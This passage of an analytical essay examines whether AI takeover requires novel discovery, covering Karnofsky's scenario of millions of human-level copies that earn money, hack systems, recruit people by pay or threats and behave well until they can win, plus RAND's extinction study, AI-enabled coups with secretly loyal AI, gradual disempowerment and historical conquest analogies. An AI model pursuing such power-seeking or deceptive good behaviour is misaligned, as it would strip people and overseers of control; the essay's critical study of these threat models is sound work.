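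Several of the simpler methods used by Lifland and colleagues agree, giving dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extend recent trends from one company, so they are less independent than they look. One of the trends is in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect AI to get better at choosing experiments, and their forecast doesn't cover AI that stays as unoriginal as it is now. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

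The distinction between the two questions matters for safety planning because even the lesser outcome would be serious. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerates after that, and thinks society could not cope with that pace.

### Which degree of self-improvement needs new principles

AI needs no new principles, and hardly any new ideas, to speed up research that people direct. People can go on proposing ideas while AI does most of the coding, experiments and analysis. Even cautious readings of the evidence suggest that this has begun to speed up progress at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agrees that the catastrophic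 risk from those models was low. Anthropic has since told investors that it may soon meet its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, and Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a distinction similar to the one between assisting and replacing researchers. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if AI lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. The second criterion for Critical does not mention originality. In the illustration where ideas take 20% of the time, a fivefold speed-up is the ceiling, so AI that contributes no ideas could approach it but not reach it, and limited compute would keep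 the speed-up lower still.

To replace researchers, AI would also have to propose ideas and choose among them about as well as they do. But most researchers have never had an idea on the level of the transformer, and ordinary AI research only requires adapting existing ideas and combining them in new ways. Current models probably can't do such research reliably yet, judging by their weak results in the research tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

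Only continued acceleration might require new principles, and even that is uncertain. If the gains come mostly from refinements, and r stays high enough to overcome the shortage of compute, AI could go a long way by working through known ideas faster than people can. If the gains come mostly from a few large inventions, refinements would run out and progress would slow until a person or an AI made the next one. A company with automated coding and experiments would still have people who could suggest a new design, and it could test their suggestions much faster than anyone could in 2017.

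## Takeover by many AI systems of ordinary skill

AI systems no cleverer than people might be able to take over if there were enough of them. A takeover happens when AI systems, or a small group using them, gain control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. Many people worry about AI improving AI because it might produce a system so far ahead of humanity that it could take over. If only such a system could do so, it would be fairly plausible that dangerous capability requires novel discovery, because the system would presumably win by inventing things.

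### Winning with technology that people lack

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known proponent of the view that a superior intelligence would win. According to Lawfare, he and his co-author Nate Soares worry about a future system that would be "smarter than humanity collectively" and could invent technologies that people don't have, rather than about any AI system that exists today.

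Yudkowsky's usual example is advanced nanotechnology, molecule-sized machines that can build things, including copies of themselves. In 2022, he imagined an AI that orders proteins over the internet and persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once.

Nobody knows whether such machines are possible. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in the 1980s that they are. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, replied in 2001 that no device could pick up and place atoms with the necessary control. On the four-step scale of novelty, building them would require a new principle or at least a very distant new combination, so an AI would have to be able to make discoveries to take over this way.

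Yudkowsky thinks a much more intelligent system would find some way to win, with or without nanotechnology. He thinks we can know this without knowing how, just as we know that AlphaGo will beat us without knowing its next move. In *Set Sail For Fail?* (Nintil, 2022), the blogger José Luis Ricón reasonably objects that we know roughly all the laws of physics that matter here, whereas someone in the tenth century could not have foreseen an air conditioner because they did not know the physics behind it. Go is also a poor model for politics, because nobody can calculate what would start a civil war in Brazil the way a program can calculate what follows from a move in Go.

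### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a takeover without superior intelligence in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. (Cold Takes is his blog.) He asks readers to assume that AI systems are trying to overthrow humanity and are coordinating with each other, and considers only whether they would succeed. Each system can do roughly what a skilled person can do by working remotely from a computer. His argument has four steps:

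1. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first AI of human skill can immediately run an enormous number of copies.
2. The copies earn money, which pays for more computers, and do research on how to run more copies on each computer. Their number could reach billions.
3. They gain access to computer systems and recruit people, by paying, persuading or threatening them.
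4. With this help they secure a base that people cannot shut down, or dare not attack, and build up their forces there until they can defeat everyone else.

Karnofsky compares this scenario to a planet of highly skilled people, about as numerous as we are, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about them even if none of them was a genius.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne call this route "supernumerosity" in *AI Survival Stories*. In their version, people bring about much of the takeover themselves by putting millions of human-level systems in control of large parts of the economy and of weapons. Karnofsky also expects people to do this by default, because it will be profitable. He doesn't think restricting the number of copies would make us safe, since an AI could still use the unused computers.

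The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario are not superintelligent, but they have ordinary human inventiveness. He compares them to well-paid scientists and engineers, and their work at their base includes developing new weapons. His argument therefore shows at most that a takeover doesn't need superintelligence. To find out whether it needs discovery, we have to ask whether the systems could still take over without inventing anything.

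### The number of copies

Karnofsky's estimate is a single division:

number of copies = C / (r × t)

C is the number of operations it takes to train the model, r is the number of operations per second it takes to run one copy, and t is the number of seconds each copy runs. He adapted his inputs, 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 per second for running, from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or 317 million years of running time. The computers that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

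The estimate assumed that AI with human-level skill would arrive around 2036 and require an enormous training run. Current models take much less compute to train, and according to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Companies rarely publish how much computing power their models need to run, but we can estimate it. Producing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for each parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and produces 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 operations per second. The table applies this formula to this model and to two alternatives.

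| What we count | Total operations | Operations per second for one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run (2022 estimate) | 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| A training run at the 2026 level | 10^26 | 10^13 | 317,000 |
| The same run, with a model ten times as large | 10^26 | 10^14 | 32,000 |
| A year's use of a million AI chips, at 10^14 useful operations per second each | 3.2 × 10^27 | 10^13 | 10 million |

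So the number for a single training run has fallen by a factor of 1,000 or more. But a company can use more computers than it used for one run. The fleet in the last row is plausible for one of the largest AI companies, and it could run more copies than any country has soldiers.

Ricón argues that counting operations is misleading, because a chip also has to hold the model in its memory. His example is GPT-3, a model from 2020 that takes up 350 gigabytes. The 1,024 chips that reportedly trained it had 32 gigabytes each, so they could hold only about 90 copies at a time. By counting operations he gets 125,000. (His own inputs give about 86,000, but the point is the same.)

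The correction is justified but too large, because one copy in memory can handle many conversations at once, which is how companies serve their customers. If each of the 90 copies could handle 100 conversations, the chips could run 9,000 agents at once.

It is harder to estimate how much useful work each copy can do. At 50 tokens a second, a copy writes more than 2,000 words a minute without stopping, far more than any person. But it may need thousands of words of reasoning for something a person sees at a glance, and the models that Epoch AI tested still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Karnofsky's argument is about skilled workers, and ten million copies of a model like that would not be equivalent to ten million of them.

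### Taking the inventions out

In his essay, Ricón set aside everything that sounded to him like science fiction. He assumed that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that AI cannot greatly improve itself, that it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist, and that no remaining scientific discovery could radically strengthen it. He also assumed that it has a harmful goal and no safeguards. The resulting system still has great speed, perfect memory and better strategic planning than people have.

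He compares it to Google's whole staff, if they could read each other's minds, remember everything and think 100 times faster. Most of what slows a large company down, such as meetings, turnover and layers of managers, would disappear. He concludes that such a system could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

This is good evidence against the discovery requirement, but it doesn't test ordinary skill. Ricón's system understands the world far more accurately than any person does, and a staff of Google's size that thinks 100 times faster is hardly ordinary. Ricón removes the new technology but keeps the superior mind, while Karnofsky does nearly the opposite, so neither quite describes a takeover by systems that have ordinary skill and make no new discoveries.

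We can describe one by going through the steps again and asking what each would need if nobody invented anything.

| Step | What existing knowledge supplies | What might have to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Running many copies | Ordinary cloud computing | Nothing, once a model of human skill exists |
| Earning money | Programming, trading and other remote work | Nothing |
| Getting into computer systems | Known flaws and zero-days of familiar kinds | New combinations, against the best defences |
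| Recruiting people | Pay, persuasion and threats | Nothing |
| Holding a base that people cannot shut down | Property, allied governments and conventional weapons | Probably nothing |
| Defeating armed forces | Existing weapons, if people make and operate them | Robots that can fight and make weapons, if people refuse |
| Surviving without people | Partly automated factories and power stations | Machines that can mine, build and repair everything the computers need |

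The need for something new is mostly in the last two rows. Ricón largely agrees. He writes that an AI without nanotechnology needs either cooperative humans or many general-purpose robots, and he doubts that anyone could develop great robots without trial and error and on-site experts.

Surviving without people would be the hardest part. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. An AI that killed or lost all its human workers would have to replace that supply chain before its own chips wore out. Most of the work would be engineering rather than science, but with a huge number of practical problems that nobody has solved yet.

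An AI that ruled people could have them run the mines and power stations, as governments do, so it would not need to find a way to replace their labor. A takeover by systems incapable of novel discovery would therefore look much more like a coup than an extermination, at least for the first few decades.

### Shared mistakes, crowding and resistance

Even for a coup, a large number of copies may be worth less than it seems. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as the agents did in the research study by Kirgis and colleagues. Statisticians use a formula for how many independent opinions a group of correlated ones is worth:

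n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of opinions, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If ρ is 0.2, a million copies are worth about five independent advisers. A plan that looks good to all of them may have a flaw that none of them can see, and a takeover might allow only one attempt. (The formula applies to judgement. If the task is to translate a million documents, a million copies really are a million translators.)

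Adding more copies also brings diminishing returns, in both research and income. If research speed grows only with the square root of the amount of work, as in Cotra's calculation, 100 times as many copies make research only 10 times as fast. Karnofsky imagines each copy earning as much as a highly paid professional, but if ten million copies offer the same services, competition should push the price down towards the cost of running the copies. The first copies might earn a lot from trading or programming, and the rest much less.

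Outnumbering people also doesn't give a group power over them if they control what the group depends on. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people outnumbered everyone else by about eight to one, yet the colonists ruled them for decades before the revolution that created Haiti. AI systems depend on others even more, since they run on computers that people own, power and repair. Karnofsky admits that the threat of being switched off would make things harder for them. He expects them to behave well until they have a real chance of success, as rebels often do, so he thinks we might get some warning signs but still act too late.

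Perhaps the most important open question is whether AI systems from rival companies would take the same side. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could dominate. He replies that this doesn't help if the systems coordinate against humans. That is true, but he assumes from the start that they would. Copies of one model may well share a goal, but models trained in different ways by different companies have no obvious reason to. If models from different companies don't coordinate, humans could have millions of copies on their side.

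In a debate under *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, one critic complains that the statement assumes a sudden jump to superintelligence. He thinks a takeover would be about a third as likely if there were first three years of AI at about the human level, partly because those systems could help with safety research. A defender compares this to raising a dragon. However long people spend with the baby, they have no experience with a dragon that can burn down the city, and they have to be right about it the first time.

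The critic's argument seems stronger for takeover by many ordinary systems than for takeover by a genius. Ten million copies of a familiar model are less mysterious than a new kind of mind, and their owners can increase the number gradually and see what happens. But the dragon story still has some force, because systems that behave well while they are weak might not do so once they are able to take over.

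### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of three tried to refute their starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Like Karnofsky, they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

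They considered three threats:

- *Nuclear war.* The world has more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI could launch them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- *Disease.* A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
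- *Climate.* Ordinary global warming would not be enough. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, though, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely difficult for an AI but not impossible. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, hide its actions and persuade people to help, and keep operating after society collapsed.

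The climate scenario needs no new chemistry, because factories already make the gases involved. The obstacle is producing a vast quantity of them without being stopped by the rest of the world. Only the disease scenario clearly calls for designing something new. Of the requirements, the fourth is the one that might need inventions, because it means running machines without people.

However, extinction is a much higher bar than takeover. An AI that governed the survivors of a nuclear war would have succeeded by Karnofsky's standard and failed by RAND's. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the related criticism that past genocides show killing a population takes little technology once somebody controls it, and that an AI with permanent control would have no reason to hurry. This seems right, and it means RAND's physical calculations are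 mostly about an AI that tries to kill everyone *without* first taking over. They are less relevant to whether an AI could take over, which depends on politics as well as physics.

### Coups by small groups

A human leader who wants to seize a country may need much less AI capability than an AI acting alone would. A president or general already has money, buildings, weapons and legal authority, so most of Karnofsky's steps are already complete, but such a leader often can't count on people to obey. When hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

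Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this safeguard by replacing the people who might refuse. They are most concerned about three developments. Leaders could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone involved in training AI could give it secret loyalties. A few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan strategy and develop weapons.

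Replacing people with AI systems that always obey could make a coup easier. Suppose, using invented figures, that a coup needs ten military units and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI systems replace seven of the units, the chance that the other three obey is 0.8³, or about 51%. Real officers' decisions are not independent, because officers watch each other closely and both refusal and obedience can spread.

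This calculation doesn't involve any discovery. The AI has to do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials reliably, and its weaknesses in judgement would make that harder. Armies would also need many more robots and autonomous weapons, but improving and mass-producing these is very different from inventing a new principle. The loyal-workforce route depends least on originality, and the sole-access route depends on it most, because its advantage could come partly from new weapons.

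A human coup carried out with AI could also help AI systems that have goals of their own. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a leader who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it, since the purpose of using AI was to do without them. But if the AI handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that its makers had made it obedient.

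### Losing control without a struggle

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it, even if every AI system did what its user asked and none sought power.

Institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but Kulveit and colleagues think a more important and less visible reason is that economies, cultures and states have always needed people in order to function. Wages make up around 60% of American national income, so companies have customers with money to spend. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't treat these people too badly for too long. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions can neglect people and still thrive.

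Competition pushes companies and states to replace people with AI. A company that keeps humans in charge loses to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers falls behind its rivals. Attempts to fix the problem can also make it worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer go hungry, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them.

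In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping it.

Their best evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and are often less accountable to them. This evidence is contested. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who had followed countries over long periods, found that relying more on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even the richest oil state has needed human police and soldiers, so none of these cases shows what happens when a state can do without them.

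Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so he expects conflict, reversals and differences between countries, some of them before the most advanced AI arrives.

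He is right that history rarely follows a smooth curve, but he somewhat overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that resistance works through strikes, votes, spending and the threat of revolt, and that AI weakens each of these. So the disagreement is largely about timing. People have real bargaining power if they organise while employers and armies still need them, but they may have very little left if they wait until they have lost their jobs.

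Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can do nearly every job, which is a demanding condition, but it doesn't require a new principle or a secret plan. Even if a lasting inability of AI to make discoveries kept human scientists indispensable, it would protect very few people. UNESCO counted about nine million full-time researchers in the world in 2018, fewer than one in 500 people of working age, and a state that had to keep its scientists happy could still ignore everyone else.

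## Conquests won with existing technology

Small groups of people have conquered countries, often without inventing anything. If AI could do the same, a takeover wouldn't depend on discovery. But conquests are tricky evidence because historians disagree about why the winners won, and we remember successful expeditions much better than failed ones.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The best-known version of this argument is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, offered the three conquerors as counterexamples to a simple picture people have of takeover, which he described in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that picture, an AI starts out in a laboratory with hardly any money or power, so it would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than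 the rest of the world combined.

| Conqueror | European troops | Opponent | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 at the landing in 1519, about 1,000 at the final siege | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Just over two years | Capture of the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | The larger Inca empire | About a year to take the capital, Cuzco, but 40 to end resistance | Spanish rule over the whole empire |
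| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Port cities around the Indian Ocean | Five years, from 1510 to 1515 | Portuguese control of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz |

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army. A revolt then drove him out of the city, and he came back with a huge army of local allies. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting.

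Kokotajlo thinks better weapons only partly explain these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better. In his view, the invaders were also more skilled at strategy and diplomacy because of their experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century.

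In the talk, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. He concluded that an AI with a modest edge in technology and cunning could gain power in the same way, perhaps without any new physical technology. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough.

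### Smallpox

The most common objection is that disease defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed an enormous number of people who had no immunity. In the 1520s an epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir. Two of the emperor's other sons fought a civil war over the throne, and Pizarro arrived just after one of them had won.

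Kokotajlo replies that Albuquerque had no help from disease. He also argues that disease alone cannot explain the defeat of a far stronger empire. If an empire is 10,000 times as strong as its invaders and disease removes 90% of its strength, it is still 1,000 times as strong as they are.

One critic answered that an empire's strength can fall faster than its population, because an empire that loses most of its people, including its ruler, may also lose its chain of command. If its power to resist fell by 99.9%, it would be only ten times as strong as the invaders, who might then win with good swords and a little luck.

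The order of events in Mexico partly supports each side. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, smallpox came with the troops Cortés brought back from the coast in 1520. He had already held the emperor hostage for months by then, without any help from the disease. But on the night of 30 June, Aztec warriors drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, killing half of them and thousands of their allies. Smallpox then struck the city while Cortés was recovering and killed the new emperor, and Cortés captured the city afterwards.

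Kokotajlo points out that smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies, and the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard. Kokotajlo has since read several histories of the conquests and has not changed his mind. The critics have the better case in Peru, because the epidemic apparently caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Still, civil wars are common enough that an invader could find one to exploit without an epidemic.

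### Allies who did most of the fighting

Historians also reject the claim that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, and his 1,000 Spaniards made up about 1% of the army.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that local people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Many recent historians agree. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight books on the conquests and calls it misleading even to ask how a small group of Spaniards beat massive empires. The people of Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' most important allies, had their own reasons for wanting to destroy Tenochtitlan and found the Spaniards useful. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies"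 because local leaders often started the alliances.

Kokotajlo knows about the allies and counts the ability to win them as part of the conquerors' cunning. This is reasonable up to a point, but it gives the Spaniards credit for plans that were partly Tlaxcalan. It also doesn't explain how the partner that supplied 1% of the army came to rule the other 99%, which is more relevant to AI than the battles are.

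This took the Spaniards decades. At first they left many local rulers in place and governed through them, while more settlers arrived and further epidemics weakened the local population. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped the Spanish against a rival kingdom and then rebelled against them twice. So the allies had time to notice what was happening, but they were too divided to stop it.

### How large the technical edge was

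In a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), Restall names disease, native disunity and steel swords as the main causes of Spanish success, and thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. Guns mattered much less because they were scarce and slow to load, and humid air ruined the powder. The art historian Samuel Edgerton, who reviewed Restall's book in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), thinks Restall underrates horses. The Spaniards had few, but their opponents had none and no good defence against a charging lancer.

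Swords, armour and cavalry were all ancient. A Roman army could have brought cavalry and iron swords and armour 1,500 years earlier if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. The conquerors discovered no new weapon, which supports part of Kokotajlo's argument. But a gap of many centuries in military equipment is large, even if the invaders considered their swords ordinary, and this weakens his claim that their edge was modest.

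The gap also makes the American conquests poor evidence against the discovery requirement. Steel and horses were familiar to the Spaniards but new to the people they attacked, who had to work out how to counter them during the war. For the Aztecs, meeting Cortés was therefore more like meeting an AI that had made discoveries. An AI that could use only existing technology would not have this advantage over us, because we would have the same technology and know what it could do.

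### Albuquerque against people who had guns

Albuquerque is a better test because many of his enemies had cannon, sometimes more than he did. Roger Lee de Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, finds that the Portuguese had a real advantage at sea in the first decades of the century, but a much smaller one on land. Their ships were fast, and strong enough to fire heavy guns from the side, while some Asian merchant ships were built without iron nails.

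In 1512 Albuquerque tried to recapture a fort near Goa with his ships' guns, but they couldn't break its walls. He won by landing soldiers in mixed formations of pikes and arquebuses, which were early handheld guns. Portuguese veterans had learned to fight this way in the Italian wars, so he was adapting a known method.

The next year Albuquerque attacked Aden, the port that controls the entrance to the Red Sea, with 20 ships, 1,700 Portuguese and 800 soldiers from south-west India. The ladders broke under the weight of the men climbing them, stranding some of them on top of the wall. By midday he had withdrawn. He later admitted that he should have scouted the city first.

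The failure mattered because Albuquerque aimed to control the whole region's trade, and without Aden he couldn't stop merchants from sending spices to Egypt through the Red Sea. Kokotajlo's essay says that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, the year of the defeat, and doesn't mention Aden.

Portugal's opponents also learned quickly. A Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese in 1522, partly with guns copied from captured Portuguese ones. In 1547 a Portuguese governor landed about 1,800 men to fight the sultan of Gujarat, who had about 5,000. The sultan's troops retreated, and the governor called off the pursuit when he realised that they were luring his men away from their ships. A year later, a Portuguese official complained to the king that the whole world was full of firearms.

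The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority before the Industrial Revolution. His article *Myths of military revolution* attributes their expansion to local support and, above all, to their deference to powerful Asian and African states. On this view, the Portuguese kept their ports largely because they didn't seriously threaten inland rulers, many of whom cared more about land than about the sea.

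Sharman is convincing about the large Asian empires but probably goes too far overall. Ships that could win almost any sea battle were a military advantage, even if they were no use 20 kilometres inland. His argument is awkward for both sides of the debate about AI. If he is right, military invention mattered less, but the conquests were also less impressive, since the invaders mostly avoided opponents who could have crushed them.

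### Mongolia, Bengal and France

In three other conquests, the opponents knew each other's weapons fairly well. Historians usually attribute these victories to how the winners organised and used their forces.

In 1206 Genghis Khan united the tribes of the Mongolian steppe, probably about a million people. By 1279 his successors ruled all of China and much of the land between there and eastern Europe. Their main weapon, a powerful bow fired from horseback, had been used on the steppe for well over a thousand years. The division of the army into tens, hundreds and thousands was also old. Genghis Khan changed the army by splitting many of the tribes among these units, so that soldiers would follow their commanders and not their chiefs.

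His successors could coordinate armies across great distances. In April 1241 one Mongol army defeated Polish and German troops at Legnica, and two days later another defeated the Hungarians at Mohi, hundreds of kilometres away. They were also quick to use other people's skills. When they couldn't break the walls of Xiangyang, a Chinese city that held out for five years, they brought in engineers from the Middle East, who built counterweight trebuchets, large stone-throwing machines that were well known there but new in China.

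The British East India Company relied more on intrigue. At Plassey in 1757, its commander Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the ruler of Bengal had about 50,000. Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, who kept a large part of the army out of the battle. The Company lost about 20 men. (According to the usual account, its soldiers also covered their gunpowder when it rained, and their opponents didn't.)

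After a much harder battle in 1764, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which had at least 20 million people. The taxes let it pay more Indian soldiers, whom it drilled in the European way. The drill and the muskets were decades old, and the French in India had already trained local soldiers the same way. This is perhaps the closest parallel to Kokotajlo's account, in which a small organisation makes a deal, wins a battle and uses the proceeds to grow.

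Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995), the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts about 2,400 German tanks and about 4,200 Allied ones, and many of the French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. He argues that Germany had no long-prepared plan for lightning war. It gambled heavily by sending most of its tanks through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, and commanders on the spot then advanced faster than their superiors wanted. Ten days after the attack began, German forces had reached the Channel and cut off the best Allied armies.

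The American historian Ernest May puts more weight on intelligence in *Strange Victory* (2000). German planners studied how French commanders were likely to react and correctly expected them to be slow. The French had signs of an attack through the Ardennes but did not put them together. May thinks the Allies could well have won if the French had done so.

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that armies can survive modern weapons only by using cover, spreading out, combining different kinds of troops and keeping reserves well behind the front, and that skill at this usually matters more than numbers or equipment. In 1940 the Germans broke through at Sedan, where the French defence was thin and had too few reserves nearby. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks than the Germans had there, but they met a deep, well-prepared defence,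 lost hundreds of tanks and advanced only about ten kilometres.

| Conquest | Newly invented | Newly combined | Done better than the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru | Nothing, though much of the equipment was new to the defenders | Spanish troops with far larger local armies | Taking hostages, finding allies |
| Indian Ocean ports | Little, apart from recent improvements to ships' guns | Heavy guns with fast ocean-going ships | Attacking where ships could help |
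| Mongol empire | Nothing essential | Steppe cavalry with engineers from China and the Middle East | Coordination over long distances |
| Bengal | Nothing | European drill with Indian soldiers and Indian tax revenue | Bribery, intrigue, regular pay |
| France | Improved tanks, aircraft and radios, but no new kind of weapon | Tanks, infantry, artillery and radio in one fast-moving force, with support from aircraft | Surprise, quick decisions, concentration of force |

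None of these conquests required a new principle. Most used a new combination of existing technology, or at least a known combination in a new place, so they took more than following old instructions. If every new combination counts as a discovery, then conquerors do make discoveries, but AI now makes discoveries of that kind too.

The last column probably explains more than the others. In 1940 both sides had tanks and radios, and in Bengal both sides had muskets and cannon. The losers could have done nearly everything the winners did.

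### When an invention made the difference

Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of a military advantage that required new technology, because no reorganisation of existing forces could have let one aircraft destroy a city. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in early August. Japan announced its surrender within a week of the second bombing.

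Even so, it isn't clear that the bomb decided the war. American submarines and bombers had already cut off Japan's supplies, and a raid on Tokyo in March had killed roughly 100,000 people with ordinary incendiary bombs. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two atomic attacks. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet declaration influenced Japan's leaders more than the bombs did. The United States then had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't use them to conquer the world. So a revolutionary weapon isn't always enough for a takeover, especially when the country that has it doesn't want to take over.

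The European conquest of Africa is a clearer example. Europeans had held forts on the African coast for centuries but controlled only about a tenth of the continent in 1870. By 1914 they controlled about nine tenths. Their soldiers now had quinine to protect them from malaria, along with quick-firing rifles and machine guns. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops killed more than 10,000 opponents in a morning and lost about 50 men.

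Ethiopia kept its independence largely because its army had also bought modern rifles, which it used to defeat Italy at Adwa in 1896. The Europeans needed a weapon that their opponents lacked, and someone else had already invented it. The general at Omdurman made no discovery, and neither would an AI that used a secret weapon stolen from a government laboratory.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected people to accuse him of choosing convenient examples. He answers that three conquerors from one small region, within a few decades, can hardly be a coincidence. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found Albuquerque after a short search.

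That is better than collecting famous names, but it is a weak test because he was looking only for successes. He also denied that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes, but Restall says failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Early campaigns in Yucatán and the mountains of Oaxaca failed, as did an expedition into the Amazon. Dyck mentions two more failures. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire and lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for less than thirty years.

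When someone at his talk asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. He added that there were no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas to conquer. That is a fair point about how much there was to win, but the failures still count when estimating how often small forces won. Elsewhere, Portugal's king invaded Morocco in 1578 with about 17,000 men. He was defeated and killed, and most of his army was lost.

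The other cases also don't show how often such conquests succeed, because they leave out the failed attempts. The Mongols failed twice to conquer Japan, and a year after the fall of France, Germany attacked the Soviet Union with many of the same commanders and methods and eventually lost.

The old numbers are also unreliable, usually in ways that make the winners look better. Some Portuguese chroniclers wrote that about 100 Portuguese defended the Indian port of Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus estimates that about 130 Portuguese and Cochin's small army faced at most 5,000. That reduces the odds from 800 to 1 to at most about 38 to 1, not counting the local defenders.

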